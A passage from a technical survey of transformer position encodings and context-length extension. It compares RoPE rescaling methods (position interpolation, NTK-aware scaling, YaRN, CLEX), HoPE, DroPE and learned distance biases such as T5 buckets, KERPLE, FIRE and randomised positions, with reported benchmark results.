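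Liu, Yan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 with a rotary base of 500 on its original length of 4,096 tokens. The longest wavelength is then about 2,850 tokens, so every pair completes a turn within the training length. Perplexity rose gently on longer inputs, with no sharp break even past 48,000 tokens. After fine-tuning on 16,000 tokens, the usable range, judged by perplexity, was close to a million tokens.

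A larger base slows all pairs except the fastest, so the slow pairs stay within the angles seen in training for longer. Liu, Yan and colleagues predict a definite limit of 2π β^(d_crit/d) tokens for a larger base β, where d_crit of the d dimensions are critical. With a base of 1,000,000 and 92 critical dimensions out of 128, the limit is about 129,000 tokens. In their experiments, perplexity was stable up to roughly the predicted length and then rose quickly. Of the bases they tried for fine-tuning, the original 10,000 was the worst.

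The results for small bases are less impressive than they look, because they rest on perplexity and next-token accuracy, neither of which shows that a model uses distant text. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* argues that keeping angles within the range seen in training can produce only a superficial long-context ability, and that the size of the base limits how much context a model can use. With a base of 500, no single pair of dimensions can order positions tens of thousands of tokens apart, so the million-token result is probably weak extrapolation.

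### Rescaling the rotations

The simplest fix, position interpolation, scales the positions in a long input down to the original range. To extend a model from length L to length L′, Chen, Wong and colleagues replace position m with mL/L′, which is the same as dividing every rotation speed by the scale factor s = L′/L. In a fourfold extension, a token 8,000 positions back gets the angles that a token 2,000 positions back had before.

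Compressing the angles reduces precision at short range. At a scale of 4, the fastest pair turns 14 degrees per token instead of 57, so the encodings of neighbouring tokens are more similar. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) shows that each pair's range and the smallest difference it can resolve grow by the same factor. The slow pairs need this compression, but *RoVE* (2026) points out that it also affects the fast pairs, whose angles would have stayed within the range seen in training without it.

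Even without further training, position interpolation keeps perplexity from rising sharply, and LLaMA 7B stayed below 20 at 8,192 tokens. After 200 steps of fine-tuning, its perplexity at that length fell below the original model's at 2,048. A version extended to 32,768 tokens reached a perplexity of 6.77 at its full length after 1,000 steps. Fine-tuning without interpolation worked far less well in the same study. After 10,000 steps at 8,192 tokens, perplexity was still higher at that length (7.69) than at 2,048 tokens (7.21).

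NTK-aware scaling spreads the compression unevenly. It appeared in a 2023 Reddit post, and its name refers to the neural tangent kernel, a theory which suggests that networks need fast-changing inputs to learn fine detail. The method raises the base to

b′ = b · s^(d/(d−2))

The speed of pair n then changes by a factor of s^(−2n/(d−2)). This factor is 1 for the fastest pair and 1/s for the slowest, so the order of neighbouring tokens stays clear. But some pairs in between slow down by less than a factor of s, so they go beyond the angles they covered in training. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023) report in *YaRN* that the method works much better than position interpolation without fine-tuning, but worse after fine-tuning. Users also have to set s higher than the factor by which they want to extend the context.

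A common variant, Dynamic NTK, increases the base as the input grows. Hugging Face's default version increases it in proportion to the target length, but Liu and colleagues note in their 2025 survey that the base should follow a power law. With Llama 2's settings the exponent is about 1.42, so a target ten times as long needs a base about 26 times as large. Proportional scaling therefore makes the base too small, which partly explains the limit on Dynamic NTK.

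YaRN, short for "yet another RoPE extension method", decides pair by pair. Peng and colleagues compute how many turns r = L/λ a pair makes within the original length. They leave its speed alone if r is above 32, divide it by s if r is below 1, and mix the two rules in between:

θ′ = (1 − γ) θ/s + γθ, with γ = (r − 1)/31 for r between 1 and 32

For Llama 2, this leaves 21 pairs unchanged, slows 18 by the full factor and slows the other 25 by less. The table shows how much of its original speed each pair keeps after an extension from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens.

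| Pair | Position interpolation | NTK-aware scaling | YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| 32 | 25% | 49% | 38% |
| 46 | 25% | 36% | 25% |
| 63 | 25% | 25% | 25% |

YaRN also multiplies all attention scores by (0.1 ln s + 1)², which is about 1.3 for a fourfold extension (s = 4). The softmax then concentrates more on the highest-scoring tokens, which should offset some attention dilution. Peng and colleagues found the formula by fitting it to the multipliers that gave several LLaMA models the lowest perplexity.

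They compared how much the different kinds of compression reduce performance on three multiple-choice benchmarks with short texts. They extended LLaMA 7B from 2,048 to 32,768 tokens with each method and fine-tuned it for 400 steps.

| Method | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.0 | 77.8 | 35.7 |
| Position interpolation | 44.8 | 70.2 | 25.9 |
| NTK-aware scaling | 47.4 | 73.9 | 27.7 |
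| YaRN without the score multiplier | 48.5 | 76.6 | 32.7 |
| YaRN | 48.1 | 77.2 | 30.0 |

Position interpolation brought the model's MMLU score almost down to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The methods that spare the fast pairs lost less, which supports the local-precision explanation. Fine-tuning on books may account for some of the loss in every row except the first.

None of these methods reliably makes distant text usable without further training. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi et al., 2025) compared YaRN with cutting the input down to the training length. The two gave almost the same results on inputs up to twice that length. Perplexity stayed level, but the model could not retrieve information from far back with either method.

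Gelberg and colleagues argue that this failure is unavoidable for any rescaling after training. Slow pairs must rotate at most 1/s as fast to keep their angles within the trained range when the context is s times longer, and heads that match content rely mostly on these pairs. In a small Qwen model rescaled by a factor of 2, a head that attends by position kept almost the same pattern, while a content-matching head attended to different tokens. A mismatch between fast and slow pairs may also contribute. After YaRN doubles the length, a token 6,000 positions back has the fast-pair angles of distance 6,000 and the slow-pair angles of distance 3,000, and no training example contained that combination. The argument applies only to use without retraining, since fine-tuning evidently lets a model adapt.

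### Learning the rescaling

The methods above use formulas that people chose by hand. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CLEX*, train a small neural network to choose the rotation speeds instead. Let z(t) be the logarithms of the speeds at scale t, so that z(1) describes the original model. The network g gives their rate of change:

dz/dt = g(z, t)

Adding up the changes in rotation speed from scale 1 to the desired scale gives a set of speeds for any length. The network starts from the rate of change that NTK-aware scaling implies, −2n / ((d − 2)t) for pair n, and learns a correction. At scale 1 the speeds are the original ones, so short inputs need not lose precision. At larger scales, how much precision is lost depends on what the network has learned.

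CLEX needs training, and at each step Chen, Li and colleagues draw a random scale and spread the position numbers of a short text over a range longer by that factor. The table shows the perplexity of Llama 2 7B on books after further training on two billion tokens with each method.

| Method and training length | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 | 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEX, 4,096 | 5.86 | 5.87 | 14.5 | 30.5 |
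| CLEX, 16,384 | 5.88 | 5.52 | 5.55 | 5.64 |
| Position interpolation, 16,384 | 5.90 | 5.72 | 6.05 | 8.75 |

CLEX keeps perplexity steady up to four times the training length, and a 13-billion-parameter version came close to eight times. It generalises to longer texts, but not clearly to new distances, because the spread-out position numbers used in training already give the model distances longer than its training texts, and the version trained on 4,096 tokens breaks down by 32,768. Random position numbers were not enough on their own, since a model trained with them but without rescaling had a perplexity above 100 at 8,192 tokens.

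On LongBench, a CLEX model trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens matched open models trained on sequences of up to 32,000. This is better evidence of practical usefulness than perplexity, though the benchmark mixes tasks of many lengths.

*LeRoPE* (2026) learns the rotation speeds in ordinary training, which improves language modelling within the training length. Beyond that length, the model gets worse more quickly than one with fixed speeds. Rescaling at test time prevents the collapse, and LeRoPE combined with YaRN gave the best results in that study. It also retrieved single needles better than ordinary RoPE at every length tested, up to 32,000 tokens. The learned speeds seem to suit the distances in training but not carry over to longer ones without rescaling.

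### Leaving slow pairs unrotated

To avoid unfamiliar scores, HoPE (high-frequency rotary position encoding) leaves slow pairs out of the rotation from the start of training. Chen, Lv and colleagues had traced these scores mainly to pairs with wavelengths between one and two training lengths, which make between half a turn and a full turn in training. Even slower pairs learned nearly constant patterns and probably represent meaning more than position.

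HoPE keeps the rotation for pairs that complete a turn within the training length and removes it from all others. The score becomes

s(i, j) = (1/√d) (rotated part from fast pairs + ordinary dot product of the remaining entries)

With Llama 2's settings, HoPE would rotate the same 92 dimensions that the critical-dimension formula picks out and use the other 36 for content alone.

Chen, Lv and colleagues trained 125-million-parameter models on 512-token sequences and tested them on copying. Each input was a list of short sequences followed by the start of one, and the model had to complete that sequence. The scores below are percentages.

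| Sequences in the list | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 77.6 | 55.8 | 9.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RoPE with YaRN | 65.2 | 49.8 | 64.4 | 50.8 | 48.6 | 39.4 |
| HoPE | 84.0 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 60.4 | 32.4 | 30.6 |
| HoPE with YaRN | 78.6 | 73.2 | 76.0 | 69.0 | 68.4 | 46.6 |

According to the paper, the 512-token boundary falls at 60 sequences. But at the stated average of 12 tokens each, 50 sequences come to about 600 tokens, which would be consistent with RoPE's sudden drop at 50 sequences. HoPE extended the useful range, but its scores still fell on longer inputs, and its perplexity rose from 8.52 at 512 tokens to 13.03 at 4,096. YaRN helped both models on long lists but hurt them on the shortest ones.

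Removing the rotation only from the pairs with wavelengths between one and two training lengths raised RoPE's average copying score from 23.8 to 38.3, while removing it only from the slower pairs raised the score only to 24.5. Full HoPE scored 60.2. When Chen, Lv and colleagues replaced all these slow pairs with extra fast ones, the average fell to 17.5, so the head evidently needs some entries that position does not affect.

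A larger test compared two models of 3 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens in sequences of 8,192. The HoPE model averaged 26.4 on eight general benchmarks, and the RoPE model averaged 24.2. Dropping the slow rotations therefore did no obvious harm to ordinary abilities, but these benchmarks provide little evidence about performance on longer inputs. HoPE's unrotated entries let the model match content at any distance, but they don't encode which of two matches is farther away.

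*CoPE*, a related design, clips RoPE's low-frequency components. A different method also called HoPE, from *HoPE* (2025), replaces RoPE's sine and cosine functions with hyperbolic ones so that attention always falls with distance. The paper reports lower perplexity and better scores on long-text tasks. Chen, Lv and colleagues argue instead that steady decay is a disadvantage when the relevant text may be anywhere in the context.

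### Removing RoPE from some layers or after training

Hybrid models such as SWAN-GPT, described above, use rotary encoding only in certain layers. Gelberg and colleagues propose a method called DroPE that removes it from every layer once it is no longer needed for training. They first train a model with RoPE, then remove the rotation and continue training briefly at the original length so that the model can adjust.

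RoPE is useful early in training because transformers without position encoding learn order slowly. Token vectors are nearly alike when training begins, so attention is nearly uniform and the training signal for any preference by position is weak. Gelberg and colleagues prove that, without position encoding, this signal is exactly zero for a sequence of identical tokens. RoPE lets heads favour particular distances between tokens as soon as training begins.

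The DroPE experiments used models with half a billion parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens. The DroPE model used RoPE for the first 14 billion tokens and no position encoding for the last 2 billion, and it matched the perplexity of a model that kept RoPE throughout. The table gives success rates on three needle tests at twice the training length, with no training on longer text. RNoPE-SWA mixes rotary layers with layers that have no position encoding.

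| Model | Several keys queried | One key among many | Several values for one key |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RoPE with position interpolation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RoPE with NTK-aware scaling | 21.1 | 19.4 | 16.5 |
| RoPE with YaRN | 17.8 | 0.5 | 14.6 |
| RNoPE-SWA | 5.2 | 25.6 | 20.6 |
| NoPE | 9.2 | 36.2 | 21.4 |
| DroPE | 28.0 | 41.6 | 23.3 |

DroPE did best on all three tests but still failed most of the time at only twice the training length. NoPE came close on two of them, which suggests that much of the gain comes from having no unfamiliar angles at test time.

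The method also works on existing models. SmolLM, a model of 360 million parameters with a training length of 2,048, scored 74.9 on a needle test after DroPE, against 48.3 with YaRN. The model recovered over 95% of its original short-text performance after less than 5 billion tokens of further training. For Llama 2 7B, the average on three long-text tasks was 26.1 with DroPE, 21.9 with NTK-aware scaling and 20.0 for the unmodified model. These gains are modest, and the comparison isn't quite even because DroPE involved further training and the rescaling methods here did not.

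### How deployed models reach long contexts

Developers mostly extend context windows by rescaling RoPE and then continuing to train on long text. For Code Llama, a 2023 programming model, they raised the RoPE base to 1,000,000 and trained on sequences of 16,000 tokens. Qwen 7B, from the same year, used Dynamic NTK. Training on long text has not become less important since. Qiao and colleagues report trillion-token training stages, and at the end of 2025 Gelberg and colleagues still described fine-tuning beyond the original length as a requirement.

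Rescaling greatly reduces the computing time this training needs. Peng and colleagues report that YaRN extended a 7-billion-parameter model's context to 64,000 tokens in 256 hours on A100 chips, while Code Llama's extension took 6,400 hours. The two extensions had different purposes, so the gap isn't due only to the efficiency of the encodings.

Training can also cover long distances without long texts. *PoSE* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) divides a short training window into chunks and skips some position numbers between them. One chunk might have positions 0 to 2,047, and the next might start at 30,000. Varying the chunks and skips from one example to the next exposes the model to distances throughout the target window, but the model still isn't trained to attend over as many tokens as a real long input contains.

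All these procedures either include longer distances in training or map them onto distances already seen in training. The model still fails, but at a longer length. Chen, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on sequences of 16,384 tokens without changing RoPE, and measured perplexity on books before and after.

| Input length relative to training | Original model, trained on 4,096 tokens | Fine-tuned on 16,384 tokens |
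|---|---|---|
| Same length | 6.04 | 5.91 |
| Twice as long | 20.5 | 18.3 |
| Four times as long | Over 100 | Over 100 |

The fine-tuned model works at four times the original length, but beyond that it breaks down in almost the same way. A larger base doesn't necessarily prevent this. Liu, Yan and colleagues say Code Llama has a usable context of over 100,000 tokens, but when Chen, Li and colleagues tested it, its perplexity rose from 7.3 at 16,384 tokens to 52 at 65,536. Code Llama's specialisation in code doesn't explain the rise, because the perplexity of Llama 2 trained on books with the same base also rose, from 5.9 to 41. It isn't clear why the two studies disagree.

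Rescaling can let a model handle texts somewhat longer than those used in fine-tuning. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with YaRN on 64,000-token texts. With a scale factor of 16, which covers 65,536 tokens, perplexity was 2.42 at that length and above 10 at 131,072 tokens. They then raised the factor to 32 and trained for 200 more steps, still on 64,000-token texts, and perplexity at 131,072 tokens fell to 2.37. The second model was never trained on a text that long, but the larger factor kept the slow pairs' angles within their original range at every distance in such a text.

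## Distance functions learned in training

ALiBi and RoPE build distance into attention with formulas chosen before training. A model can instead learn a curve for each attention head that sets how much the head favours tokens 1, 10 or 100 positions back. After training, the curve is the same for every text. Training covers only distances up to the training length, so the designer still has to decide what the curve does beyond it.

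### Clipped distances and buckets

The clipping scheme described in the first section comes from Shaw, Uszkoreit and Vaswani (2018), in *Self-Attention with Relative Position Representations*. The model adds a learned vector for the distance, clipped at a limit k, to the key before comparing it with the query:

s(i, j) = (xᵢWq) · (xⱼWk + a(c)) / √d, where c is i − j clipped to the range from −k to k

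The clipping limit k can be very low without harming translation. With k = 0, which gives the model no information about order, English-to-German translation scored 12.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. It scored 25.5 with k = 1 and between 25.8 and 25.9 with every limit tried from 2 to 256. Shaw and colleagues suggest that a model with several layers can pass on precise position information beyond the limit. They also say that clipping lets the model generalise to unseen lengths, but they did not test this separately.

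T5, a language model from 2019, reduces each vector to a single number, which the model adds to the attention score. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) describes 32 such numbers, each covering a range of distances called a bucket. The buckets get wider with distance. In a model that attends only to earlier tokens, distances from 0 to 15 have a bucket each, and a longer distance t falls into

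bucket(t) = min(31, 16 + ⌊16 · ln(t/16) / ln(128/16)⌋)

The half-brackets mean rounding down, and 128 is the maximum distance the designers set. For t = 200 the second term in the formula is 35, and for t = 50,000 it is 77. Both exceed 31, so both distances get the value of bucket 31.

| Distance | Bucket |
|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 0 to 15, one for each distance |
| 16 to 18 | 16 |
| 19 to 20 | 17 |
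| 99 to 112 | 30 |
| 113 and above | 31 |

A T5 model trained on 512-token texts has therefore learned the bias it applies at distance 50,000. But the bias is the same at distance 200, so, as with clipped vectors, a single layer cannot use it to distinguish the two distances. Later layers can partly recover the difference by combining local information from earlier ones.

Sharing a bucket also makes the head prone to attention dilution. If a head has learned a bias of −5 for bucket 31, the last bucket, and 0 for the others, and all content scores are equal, tokens in bucket 31 receive 2% of the attention in a text of 512 tokens, 37% in one of 10,000 and 86% in one of 100,000.

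Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, found both an advantage and this weakness in a very small model with one layer and one head. The model had to copy the token a fixed number of places before the last one. It was trained on sequences of 8 to 16 tokens and tested on sequences of up to 48. With ALiBi, it could copy the previous token (about 97% correct) but not the one before that (11–13%, where guessing gives 5%), because ALiBi's penalty always favours the nearer token. With a T5-style bias, which can favour any distance, the model learned both versions of the task. On longer inputs, however, its accuracy with this bias fell from 100% to 44%, while its accuracy with RoPE stayed at 100%. Singh and colleagues attribute the fall to distant positions sharing one bias value.

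### KERPLE and the shape of the penalty

KERPLE keeps ALiBi's steady decline with distance but learns how steep it should be. Chi, Ramadge and colleagues (2022), in *KERPLE*, tried several curves and got the best results for the fewest parameters from a logarithm:

b(t) = −r₁ ln(1 + r₂t)

Each head learns its own positive values of r₁ and r₂ and uses them in every layer. With 12 heads, this makes 24 learned numbers, compared with 384 for T5's buckets.

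A logarithmic penalty grows far more slowly than a linear one. The comparison below sets r₁ = r₂ = 1 and gives the linear penalty a slope of 0.046, so the two are equal at distance 100. Each weight is relative to that of a token at distance 0 with the same content score.

| Distance | Logarithmic penalty | Weight | Linear penalty | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 1/101 | 4.6 | 1/101 |
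| 10,000 | 9.2 | 1/10,001 | 461 | about 10⁻²⁰⁰ |

A good match in content can offset a penalty of 9.2, but is unlikely to offset one of 461. The smallest slope in ALiBi is much smaller than the one that gives the 461 penalty, and it subtracts 39 at distance 10,000.

Chi and colleagues trained models of 162 million parameters on 512-token sequences. The table shows perplexity on web pages, averaged over five training runs.

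| Input length | KERPLE, logarithmic | T5 bias | ALiBi | RoPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 23.9 | 23.7 | 23.9 | 24.2 |
| 2,048 | 21.6 | 21.7 | 22.5 | 62.4 |
| 8,192 | 21.3 | 25.5 | 22.3 | 185 |
| 16,384 | 21.4 | 31.4 | 22.5 | 269 |

T5's bias was slightly better than KERPLE up to 1,024 tokens but got worse from 4,096 onwards, which is what dilution through a shared last bucket would produce. The results on code and scientific papers followed the same pattern.

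These tests cut the text into separate chunks, which makes longer inputs look better, as the ALiBi experiments showed. A further test on code gives better evidence that KERPLE uses distant text. Chi and colleagues measured perplexity at each position of 4,096-token inputs and compared the model with a copy restricted to the last 512 tokens. The unrestricted model did better, and its perplexity was still falling at the end of the input. ALiBi did worse than the restricted copy at almost every position. Several KERPLE heads had learned nearly flat curves, which probably explains the difference.

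KERPLE's learned bias can only decrease as the distance between tokens grows, so a head can't use it to learn to attend to the token exactly two places back, as it could with T5's bias.

### Learned exponents that are too small

With r₂ = 1, KERPLE multiplies the weight of a token at distance t by (1 + t)^(−r₁). The sum of these factors over all distances is finite only if r₁ is above 1. Qin and colleagues' convergence condition requires a finite sum, but because r₁ is learned, whether a head meets that condition depends on training.

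The exponent makes a large difference on long texts. The values below show the share of attention that goes to tokens 512 or more positions back, assuming equal content scores.

| Exponent | Text of 16,384 tokens | Text of 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83% | 98% |
| 1 | 34% | 53% |
| 1.5 | 2.8% | 3.3% |

Ordinary training tends to produce small exponents. Lian (2026), in *Causal Optimal-Transport Attention*, trained 25-million-parameter language models on 512-token sequences with several learned logarithmic penalties, and most exponents stayed below 1. Training does not discourage small exponents because even an exponent of 0.5 does little harm in a text of 512 tokens.

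Lian then added a learned logarithmic penalty to RoPE and restricted the exponents. At 16,384 tokens, models with exponents above 1 had a loss 0.575 nats lower than models with exponents below 1. But many heads learned exponents just above 1, where attention spreads out almost as much as it does at 1. Raising the minimum exponent to 1.5 lowered the loss from 3.427 to 3.385, but ALiBi had a lower loss still, at 3.355. Like perplexity, this loss doesn't show whether a model uses distant text, so ALiBi's lead is weak evidence in its favour.

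Even without restrictions, the penalty helps RoPE at moderate lengths. In models of about 100 million parameters trained on 1,024 tokens, adding a learned logarithmic penalty to RoPE lowered perplexity from 36.5 to 20.4 at 2,048 tokens and from 21.0 to 20.6 at the training length.

*Towards Infinite Length Extrapolation* (Vetcha, 2026) adds together linear, logarithmic and square-root distance penalties, each with a learned strength, and also adapts the rotations of RoPE. A model of 30 million parameters, trained on children's stories in windows of 64 to 256 tokens, kept a fairly low perplexity up to 16,384 tokens. Vetcha argues that the extra terms preserve more distant information than ALiBi does. This holds only if training settles on a smaller linear slope than ALiBi's, because every added penalty lowers the scores of distant tokens further. The comparison may also overstate the new method's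 advantage, since ALiBi's perplexity rose steeply in these experiments but stayed level in most other studies.

Bianchessi, Aguirre and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Attention Mechanism*, interpret the bias as a prior, meaning an estimate of how much each distance matters before the model compares any content. They use a generalised Gaussian curve, whose logarithm has the form

b(t) = −(|t − μ| / α)^β

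Here μ sets the centre, α the width and β the shape. Setting μ = 0 and β = 1 gives ALiBi's straight line, and smaller values of β flatten the curve at long distances. Bianchessi and colleagues report accurate retrieval at 500 times the training length, much further than most studies test, with perplexity comparable to that of other encodings. Success at retrieval does not guarantee success at other tasks, however. In *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026), a model with T5's bias, trained on 8,000 tokens, retrieved single needles from contexts of up to 512,000 tokens, but its accuracy fell on harder tasks.

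### FIRE: distance as a fraction of the text

FIRE (functional interpolation for relative positional encoding) replaces the formula with a small neural network. Li, You and colleagues (2023), in *Functional Interpolation for Relative Positions Improves Long Context Transformers*, wanted a curve of any shape, including one that favours distant tokens. A network that takes the raw distance as its input would meet unfamiliar numbers on long texts, so they divide the distance by the position of the query:

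b(i, j) = f((i − j) / i)

A key can't be further back from the query than the start of the text, so the ratio always lies between 0 and 1. FIRE isn't purely relative, because the division gives the same distance a different ratio at a different query position.

Suppose the training length is 2,048 and the query is at position 200,000. A token 100,000 positions back has a ratio of 0.5. In training, a token 1,000 positions before a query at position 2,000 had the same ratio, so the network has learned to handle that ratio. The previous token, however, has a ratio of 1/200,000, or 0.000005. The smallest non-zero ratio in training was 1/2,048, or 0.000488, which is about 98 times larger. The ratios of all tokens from 1 to 97 positions back are below that minimum.

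All these ratios lie in the range from 0 to 1, and the network will return a plausible bias for each. But 97 distances now fall between 0, which is a token's ratio with itself, and the smallest ratio the network learned for a neighbour. The biases for these distances are likely to be almost equal, so a head that picked out the previous token in short texts may no longer do so.

Li and colleagues reduce this problem by taking logarithms before dividing. The full formula is

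b(i, j) = f( ψ(i − j) / ψ(max(L, i)) ), with ψ(x) = ln(cx + 1)

where c and the threshold L are both learned. The table compares the two kinds of ratio, with c set to 1 for illustration and the query at or past the threshold.

| Query position | Token attended to | Plain ratio | Logarithmic ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | Previous token | 0.000488 | 0.091 |
| 200,000 | Previous token | 0.000005 | 0.057 |
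| 2,048 | Half-way back | 0.5 | 0.909 |
| 200,000 | Half-way back | 0.5 | 0.943 |

With logarithms, only distances 1 and 2 give ratios below the smallest non-zero ratio seen in training, compared with the first 97 distances without logarithms. But the half-way token no longer has exactly the same ratio as in training. Its ratio is 0.943, which in training belonged to a token about 65% of the way back from position 2,048.

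The threshold L keeps the divisor constant for queries before position L, so in short texts the input depends only on the actual distance. In a model trained on 2,048 tokens, the learned thresholds were between 1,200 and 1,600. With a threshold of 1,400 and c = 1, the logarithmic ratio for the previous token is always between 0.091 and 0.096 in training. Without a threshold, it would start at 0.63 for the second token of a text and fall from there. The threshold therefore gives the network a consistent signal for neighbouring tokens, but it does not change the ratio at position 200,000.

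Both changes helped. In models of 125 million parameters trained on web text, the plain ratio gave a perplexity of 22.2 at 2,048 tokens and 28.1 at 8,192. The logarithm lowered these to 21.4 and 21.9, and the threshold lowered them to 21.2 at both lengths. The plain ratio was already failing at four times the training length, where only distances 1 to 3 fall into the gap.

| Encoding | 2,048 tokens | 4,096 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
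|---|---|---|---|
| FIRE | 21.2 | 21.0 | 21.2 |
| KERPLE | 23.8 | 23.5 | 23.5 |
| T5 bias | 21.4 | 22.1 | 24.1 |
| RoPE | 21.5 | 29.2 | 33.8 |
| ALiBi | 24.9 | 31.1 | 34.4 |

FIRE did best at every length. ALiBi's sharp rise is again unusual, so the results in its row probably reflect this training set-up more than ALiBi in general.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on seven long-text tasks at 8,192 tokens. FIRE averaged 25.6, T5's bias 24.1 and RoPE with position interpolation 23.2. After fine-tuning at the same length on questions about books and film scripts, FIRE stayed among the best up to 32,768 tokens. That is four times the fine-tuning length, far below the factor of 98 in the example above.

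The network's flexibility let some heads learn to favour nearby tokens and others distant ones, which neither ALiBi nor KERPLE allows. Li and colleagues proved that FIRE can reproduce T5's bias, ALiBi, KERPLE and Sandwich exactly. But the proof fixes a maximum length and sets the threshold to it, so it doesn't cover longer texts.

FIRE does not generally prevent dilution either. Its bias can't fall below some minimum, because the network that computes it is continuous and its input stays between 0 and 1. Every token therefore keeps at least a fixed fraction of its unpenalised weight, and in a long enough text the nearest 500 tokens together receive almost no attention unless their content stands out. Some researchers have paired FIRE with index hints, markers in the text that show which items correspond.

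### Randomised positions

Another approach leaves the encoding alone and changes the position numbers used in training. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*, choose a maximum position well above any length they expect to need, such as 2,048. For each training batch, they draw as many different numbers from that range as a sequence has tokens, then sort them. A five-token sequence might get the positions 3, 212, 790, 1,431 and 1,907, which keep the tokens in order but put random gaps between them. Over many batches, the model is trained on distances of up to 2,047, although no sequence has more than 40 tokens.

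The method works with most encodings. It even makes learned tables usable beyond the training length because, as Singh and colleagues note, it also trains the rows for those positions.

Ruoss and colleagues tested it on 15 algorithmic tasks, training on lengths of 1 to 40 and testing on lengths of 41 to 500. The table compares the accuracy, in per cent, of the best ordinary encoding and the best randomised one on some of the tasks.

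| Task | Guessing | Best ordinary encoding | Best randomised encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the missing symbol in a duplicated string | 50 | 56.5 | 100 |
| Reverse a string | 50 | 62.3 | 95.1 |
| Duplicate a string | 50 | 52.8 | 75.1 |
| Sort symbols | 20 | 91.9 | 100 |
| Add binary numbers | 50 | 54.3 | 64.5 |
| Modular arithmetic | 20 | 32.5 | 34.9 |
| Multiply binary numbers | 50 | 52.2 | 52.1 |
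| Parity | 50 | 51.9 | 52.6 |

Randomising positions raised accuracy by an average of 12 percentage points across all 15 tasks. Most of the gain came from a few tasks, and only four reached 90% accuracy. Each figure is the best of 30 training runs, so a typical run would do worse. In most cases, a relative encoding with randomised positions scored highest.

The failures on parity and multiplication suggest that these tasks need more than familiar position numbers. Ruoss and colleagues say their method addresses only one cause of poor length generalisation, and name flatter attention on longer sequences as another. They also note that the maximum position must exceed the longest test input, so users need a rough idea of that length in advance. If the maximum is far too large, the model may not see enough of the range during training.

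Another drawback of random gaps is that a fixed number of tokens no longer corresponds to a fixed distance. The mix of gaps also changes with length. When 40 tokens are placed at random among 2,048 positions, about 8% of neighbouring tokens are at most four positions apart, but with 500 tokens about 67% are. Every gap size occurs in training, but not so many small gaps in one sequence.

The more recent *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* draws positions as continuous values instead of whole numbers, so the model doesn't depend on a preset list of positions. It reports better results on ordinary commonsense questions, in addition to the gains on longer inputs described earlier.

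*Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) applies the idea to large language models by combining random positions with YaRN's rescaling during training and lengthening the training examples in stages. On BABILong, which tests reasoning about facts scattered through a long text, Qwen2.5-7B answered 90.3% of questions correctly and Olmo3-7B 88.0%. These questions had contexts of 16,000 to 128,000 tokens, all longer than the examples in this training. Adding YaRN only after training improved average accuracy by just 1%. On LongBench v2, a harder collection of long-text questions, the two models scored 41.2% and 37.1% on contexts beyond the training length.

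This is much stronger evidence than the artificial tasks provide, because the models had to use distant text to answer. But the random position numbers had already exposed the models to those distances in training, so this is not evidence that they generalise to new distances.

### The part of the curve that training doesn't reach

Lian tested this part of the curve separately by changing the bias of 30 trained models only at distances beyond their training length. Loss at the training length stayed the same to within 0.0001 nats. Loss on the longest inputs moved in the predicted direction in every model. Holding a steadily growing penalty constant from the training length onwards raised this loss by 0.039 nats on average. Giving a learned logarithmic penalty a steeper tail, with an exponent of 1.5, lowered it by 0.200 nats.

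The models' behaviour on long texts therefore depended on a choice that their training could not test. For every encoding in this section, the designer makes such a choice in advance. Clipping and buckets reuse the last trained value, FIRE rescales long distances into the range used in training, and randomised positions include larger distances in training. KERPLE and the newer penalties return new values at new distances, but the designer fixes the form of the curve and training adjusts only a few parameters.

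A bias that stays constant at long distances may suit language. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) describes a model that combines rotations with a freely learned bias for each distance. In its first layers, the learned curves fell steadily, much like ALiBi. In its upper layers, they favoured immediate neighbours, turned negative within ten tokens, returned to zero by about 100 and stayed there. Extending the last value is a natural guess for curves that level off like this, but a flat tail has the same drawbacks as T5's last bucket.

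Few of these encodings have reached large deployed models. Schröder and colleagues know of no use of KERPLE, FIRE or Sandwich outside research, and suggest that the extra computation may be one reason. KERPLE needs little extra computation, though, as a training step took 0.307 seconds, compared with 0.302 for ALiBi and 0.332 for RoPE. Zhao and colleagues argue instead that a simple bias can't represent distance patterns as complex as RoPE's combination of waves, so developers prefer RoPE for its better general performance despite its poor extrapolation.

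T5's bias is still used occasionally, for instance in the text encoder of *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026). Like the other biases here, it gives a head the same curve for every text, whether a novel or a computer program. DAPE, a later method, adjusts the bias to the text.

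## Distances that depend on the text

The encodings described so far measure distance in tokens, regardless of their content. This is awkward when the relevant text is not a fixed number of tokens away. The previous sentence may begin 5 tokens back or 60, and the line of code that last changed a variable may be 3 lines up or 300. Several methods therefore compute distances, or the penalties for them, from the text itself.

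In *Contextual Position Encoding*, Golovneva, Wang and colleagues (2024) illustrate the difficulty with a head that should attend to the most recent x in a string of x's and y's. They assume that content and position contribute separately to the score, as with an ordinary distance bias. Matching on content raises the score of every x by Δ. To prefer the latest x to the one before it, the head must also lower scores by at least δ for each step back. An x that is i tokens back then leads a y at the current position by at most Δ − iδ. With Δ = 10 and δ = 0.5, the y scores higher once the latest x is more than 20 tokens back.

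### Counting only some tokens

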